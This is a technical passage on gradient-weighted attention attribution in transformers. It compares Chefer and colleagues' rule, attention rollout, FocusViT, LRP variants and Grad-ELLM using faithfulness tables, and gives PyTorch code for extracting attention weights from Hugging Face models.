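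For example, suppose a two-layer model reads "not good". In layer 1, the entry of Ā from "good" to "not" is 0.4. In layer 2, the entries from the classification token are 0.5 to "good" and 0.1 to "not". All other entries are zero. The last layer alone would score "not" at 0.1, but the update rule gives it 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, because part of the information taken from "good" came from "not". "Good" scores 0.5. The classification token scores 1, left over from the identity matrix, and should be dropped before choosing a colour scale.

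In one test on a vision transformer, Chefer and colleagues removed image patches in order of score and measured the area under the accuracy curve:

| Method | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Chefer and colleagues' rule | 17.32 | 54.61 |

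Grad-CAM, as used here, weights the last layer's attention heads by their gradients. Attention rollout multiplies the raw attention matrices of successive layers and uses no gradients, yet it performed better than both methods that use only the last layer. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from using all the layers.

The accumulated score no longer estimates the effect of removing a token, because the gradient in layer 1 already reflects what layer 2 does with the result, and the rule then multiplies by layer 2's score too. As a result, the ranking depends on the scale of the output. If the logits in the "not good" example were ten times as large, every entry of Ā would be too. "Good" would score 5 and "not" would score 1 + 5 × 4 = 21, so their ranking would reverse even though the model would predict the same classes.

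When the model is confident, the gradients of a probability are tiny. The product of two of them is negligible, so the map shows little more than the classification token's direct attention. With this rule, explaining the logit instead of the probability can change the ranking even with only two classes.

Adding the layers' scores avoids the dependence on scale. Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026) do this for vision transformers in *FocusViT*. They also weight each head by its share of the total gradient size and skip the early layers, which they consider noisy. They choose the starting layer by testing which one gives the most faithful maps on a validation set.

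The gradient is used twice, once in the product with attention and again in the head weights, so a head whose gradients are three times as large as another's counts nine times as much if their attention weights are the same. The paper's formula differentiates the training loss, although its introduction refers to class logits. With the usual loss, setting negative values to zero would keep the patches that count against the correct class, so an implementation should use the logit or reverse the sign.

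On five image datasets, FocusViT had the highest faithfulness correlation of six methods, including LIME, SHAP and attention rollout. This is the correlation between the total score of a random set of pixels and the change in the output when those pixels are removed. But FocusViT's correlations ranged only from 0.034 to 0.156, and on the flower dataset it scored 0.035 against 0.032 for the next method. Its maps may be better than the alternatives, but they predict very little of how the output changes when pixels are removed.

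### How much of a layer's output comes from attention

Rollout usually assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally to a layer's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, tested this by extending their earlier work on norms. For each position, they split the output of the attention block into a vector from the other tokens and a vector from the token itself, which includes the residual connection. The context share is

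‖vector from other tokens‖ / (‖vector from other tokens‖ + ‖vector from the token itself‖)

The split is exact, even through layer normalisation, the step that rescales each state after the residual connection. The measured share depends greatly on what the calculation includes:

| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
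| attention weights, with half assigned to the residual connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| attention weights, value vectors and the actual residual vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| all of these and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Most of a token's state comes from its own previous state, although a heat map of the attention weights suggests that almost all of it comes from other tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues say attention adds so little because, in BERT-base, the value and output projections shrink vectors on average and large weights often fall on short vectors, such as the separator token's. They suggest this is why other researchers could replace many heads' attention patterns with uniform ones and lose almost no accuracy.

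The share varies with the model and the token. It was 37 per cent in BERT-tiny and 15 per cent in BERT-large. In BERT-base's middle and later layers, it was 19 to 30 per cent for masked words, which the model has to infer from context, compared with 15 to 20 per cent overall.

Context can accumulate across layers even if each layer adds only a little. If each of 12 layers replaced 18.8 per cent of a state with context, only about 8 per cent of the original would remain at the end. This calculation is rough because vector lengths do not combine like percentages, but it shows why it is unsafe to read a final state as a single word. The figures also leave out the feed-forward layers and measure the size of contributions rather than their effect on the prediction.

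The residual connection does not change the order of the other tokens within one row. It matters when comparing layers or accumulating scores across them, where a fixed equal split between attention and the residual connection gives attention more than twice its measured share in these models.

### Should the score follow the attention weights back?

In a model with many layers, a word also changes the attention weights of every later layer. Attention × gradient ignores this effect within a layer, so one might expect a method that accounts for it to be more accurate.

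*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite. It studies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the words. One version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes the whole share that reaches the attention step to the value vectors. Another, AttnLRP, gives half to the value vectors and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

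In a single attention layer with a linear readout, CP-LRP gives the same scores as attention × gradient. CP-LRP divides each component w_k c_k of the output among the tokens in proportion to their contributions to c_k. Token i contributes α_i v_ik, so it receives α_i w_k v_ik. Summing over k gives its total score, α_i w·v_i.

You and colleagues hid each word of a text from BERT-base in turn, recorded the change in the predicted logit, and correlated these changes with each method's scores:

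| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Treating attention as constant more than doubled the correlation on SST, mostly because of the middle and later layers. It hardly helped on IMDB, where the reviews are longer and words are more likely to duplicate one another. In a test that removed many words in order of score, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and CP-LRP did better on IMDB.

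You et al. attribute part of AttnLRP's error to its linear estimate of the softmax step. As with the energy gradient and attention self-repair, this estimate can be close to zero even when removing a token would have a large effect. They also show that AttnLRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. For 2 × 3 × 4, it gives the factors scores of 6, 6 and 12 if 2 × 3 is computed first, but 12, 6 and 6 if 3 × 4 is computed first.

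*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports similar evidence from images. A method that held attention fixed in a vision transformer scored 0.711 at locating the relevant object, and letting the full gradient through the attention block lowered the score to 0.624. Locating an object is a different test from faithfulness, but both results suggest that ignoring the route through the attention weights is a reasonable default as well as a way to save computation.

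### Attention × gradient in current language models

Huang and Chan also tested Grad-ELLM, described earlier, with the original softmax weights instead of its rescaled similarities. This version is essentially attention × gradient at the last position, with negatives set to zero and the scores summed over layers, so the results are direct evidence of how that score performs in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

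In that test, they deleted tokens from the highest score down, or inserted them in the same order, and recorded how often the predicted class differed from the original. The figures are averages over three classification datasets:

| Model | Score | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | random | 0.231 | 0.213 |
| Llama | raw attention, last layer | 0.276 | 0.152 |
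| Llama | Grad-ELLM with softmax weights | 0.284 | 0.158 |
| Mistral | random | 0.238 | 0.224 |
| Mistral | raw attention, last layer | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| Mistral | Grad-ELLM with softmax weights | 0.270 | 0.176 |

Both scores beat random ones, but raw attention did better in three of the four comparisons, so the gradient's clear advantage in older classifiers does not hold for these rankings. This agrees with the earlier results for transformers, where attention × gradient was good at finding the sign of the top token but worse at ranking the rest.

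Huang and Chan are mainly concerned with a flaw in two existing "soft" measures of faithfulness, which treat each score as a probability. In the sufficiency test, a word with a score of 0.8 stays in the text 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise its embedding is set to zero. A method that gives every word a high score therefore keeps more of the text and preserves the prediction for that reason alone. On IMDb reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for soft sufficiency, where higher is better. Raw attention kept 17 words and got 0.052. Grad-ELLM got the highest result, 0.138, but kept 62 words.

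Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.5 gives 0.81 and 0.25, which lowers their average from 0.70 to 0.53 without changing their order. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and take the area under the curve.

After the correction, no method was clearly best at sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had the highest average for comprehensiveness in both models, but in Llama this depended on one dataset:

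| Comprehensiveness in Llama | Raw attention | DeepLIFT | Grad-ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| average of five datasets | 0.768 | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| average without BoolQ | 0.567 | 0.552 | 0.550 |

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. On the other four datasets together, raw attention was slightly ahead. The comparison also favours Grad-ELLM a little, because Huang and Chan chose the number of layers separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they report. The best number was not always the maximum, so anyone who adds scores over layers should choose the number of layers on separate data.

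Speed is a stronger argument for Grad-ELLM. On Llama, it explained a review in 0.32 seconds, while value zeroing, which removes one token's value vector at a time and reruns the model, took 45 seconds.

### Getting the weights out of a current model

All of these scores require the attention weights, which current software often does not store. According to *Attention backends* in Hugging Face's documentation for version 5 of its Transformers library, basic attention builds the full attention matrix in memory, while optimised versions rearrange the calculation to avoid the memory traffic. The optimised versions produce the same output but may have no matrix to return.

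This is because the matrices are so large. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the attention weights for a text of 8,000 tokens would take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

For short texts, the simplest solution is to load the model with basic attention, which the library calls "eager", and to ask for the weights. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes the result as one tensor per layer, with dimensions for the batch, the heads, the queries and the keys. The weights are those after the softmax. This code applies Chefer and colleagues' rule to a BERT-style classifier:

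```
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    name, attn_implementation="eager").eval()
out = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)
y = out.logits[0, k]                           # logit of class k
grads = torch.autograd.grad(y, out.attentions)

R = torch.eye(out.attentions[0].shape[-1])
for A, G in zip(out.attentions, grads):
    A_bar = (A[0] * G[0]).clamp(min=0).mean(dim=0)
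    R = R + A_bar @ R
scores = R[0, 1:]                              # leave out the classification token
```

Choosing eager attention explicitly is safer than relying on the library to switch to it. According to an older Hugging Face note on BERT, SDPA, PyTorch's built-in fast attention, cannot return weights, and the library falls back to eager attention with a warning, but this behaviour may differ between versions. Hugging Face's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* records a fault in version 5 that made CLIP, a model for images and text, return no weights even when they were requested correctly. A script should therefore check that the weights exist and have the expected shape.

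For long texts, you can keep the fast kernel and recompute only the row you need. For the last position, you save its query and all the keys in each layer, after the model has applied its position encoding, and take the softmax of their scaled dot products. The rows for the 8,000-token text take about 16 megabytes. You can then compute attention × gradient for that row with the identity given above for several heads, using only these weights, the value vectors and the gradient with respect to each attention layer's output. You can check the recomputed weights by multiplying them by the value vectors and comparing the sum with the layer's actual output.

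The learned sink parameter in models such as DeepSeek-V4 also affects the weights. In the usual form, it adds a constant to the denominator of the softmax:

α_i = exp(e_i) / (exp(s) + Σ_j exp(e_j))

The sink parameter s makes the token weights sum to less than 1. In the four-token restaurant review, a sink with exp(s) = 10 would halve every weight and reduce the output from 0.59 to 0.295. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 would hide this reduction and make a head that sends 99 per cent of its attention to the sink look as active as any other.

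The formulas for removal still work if the sink counts as one more token with a value vector of zero. However, the centred score loses one of its advantages, because adding the same vector to every token's value vector no longer cancels out when the sink's value stays at zero. Summing each row of the returned weights shows whether this applies. If a row sums to 1 in a model with a sink term, the software has either included a column for the sink or rescaled the weights, and the number of columns shows which.
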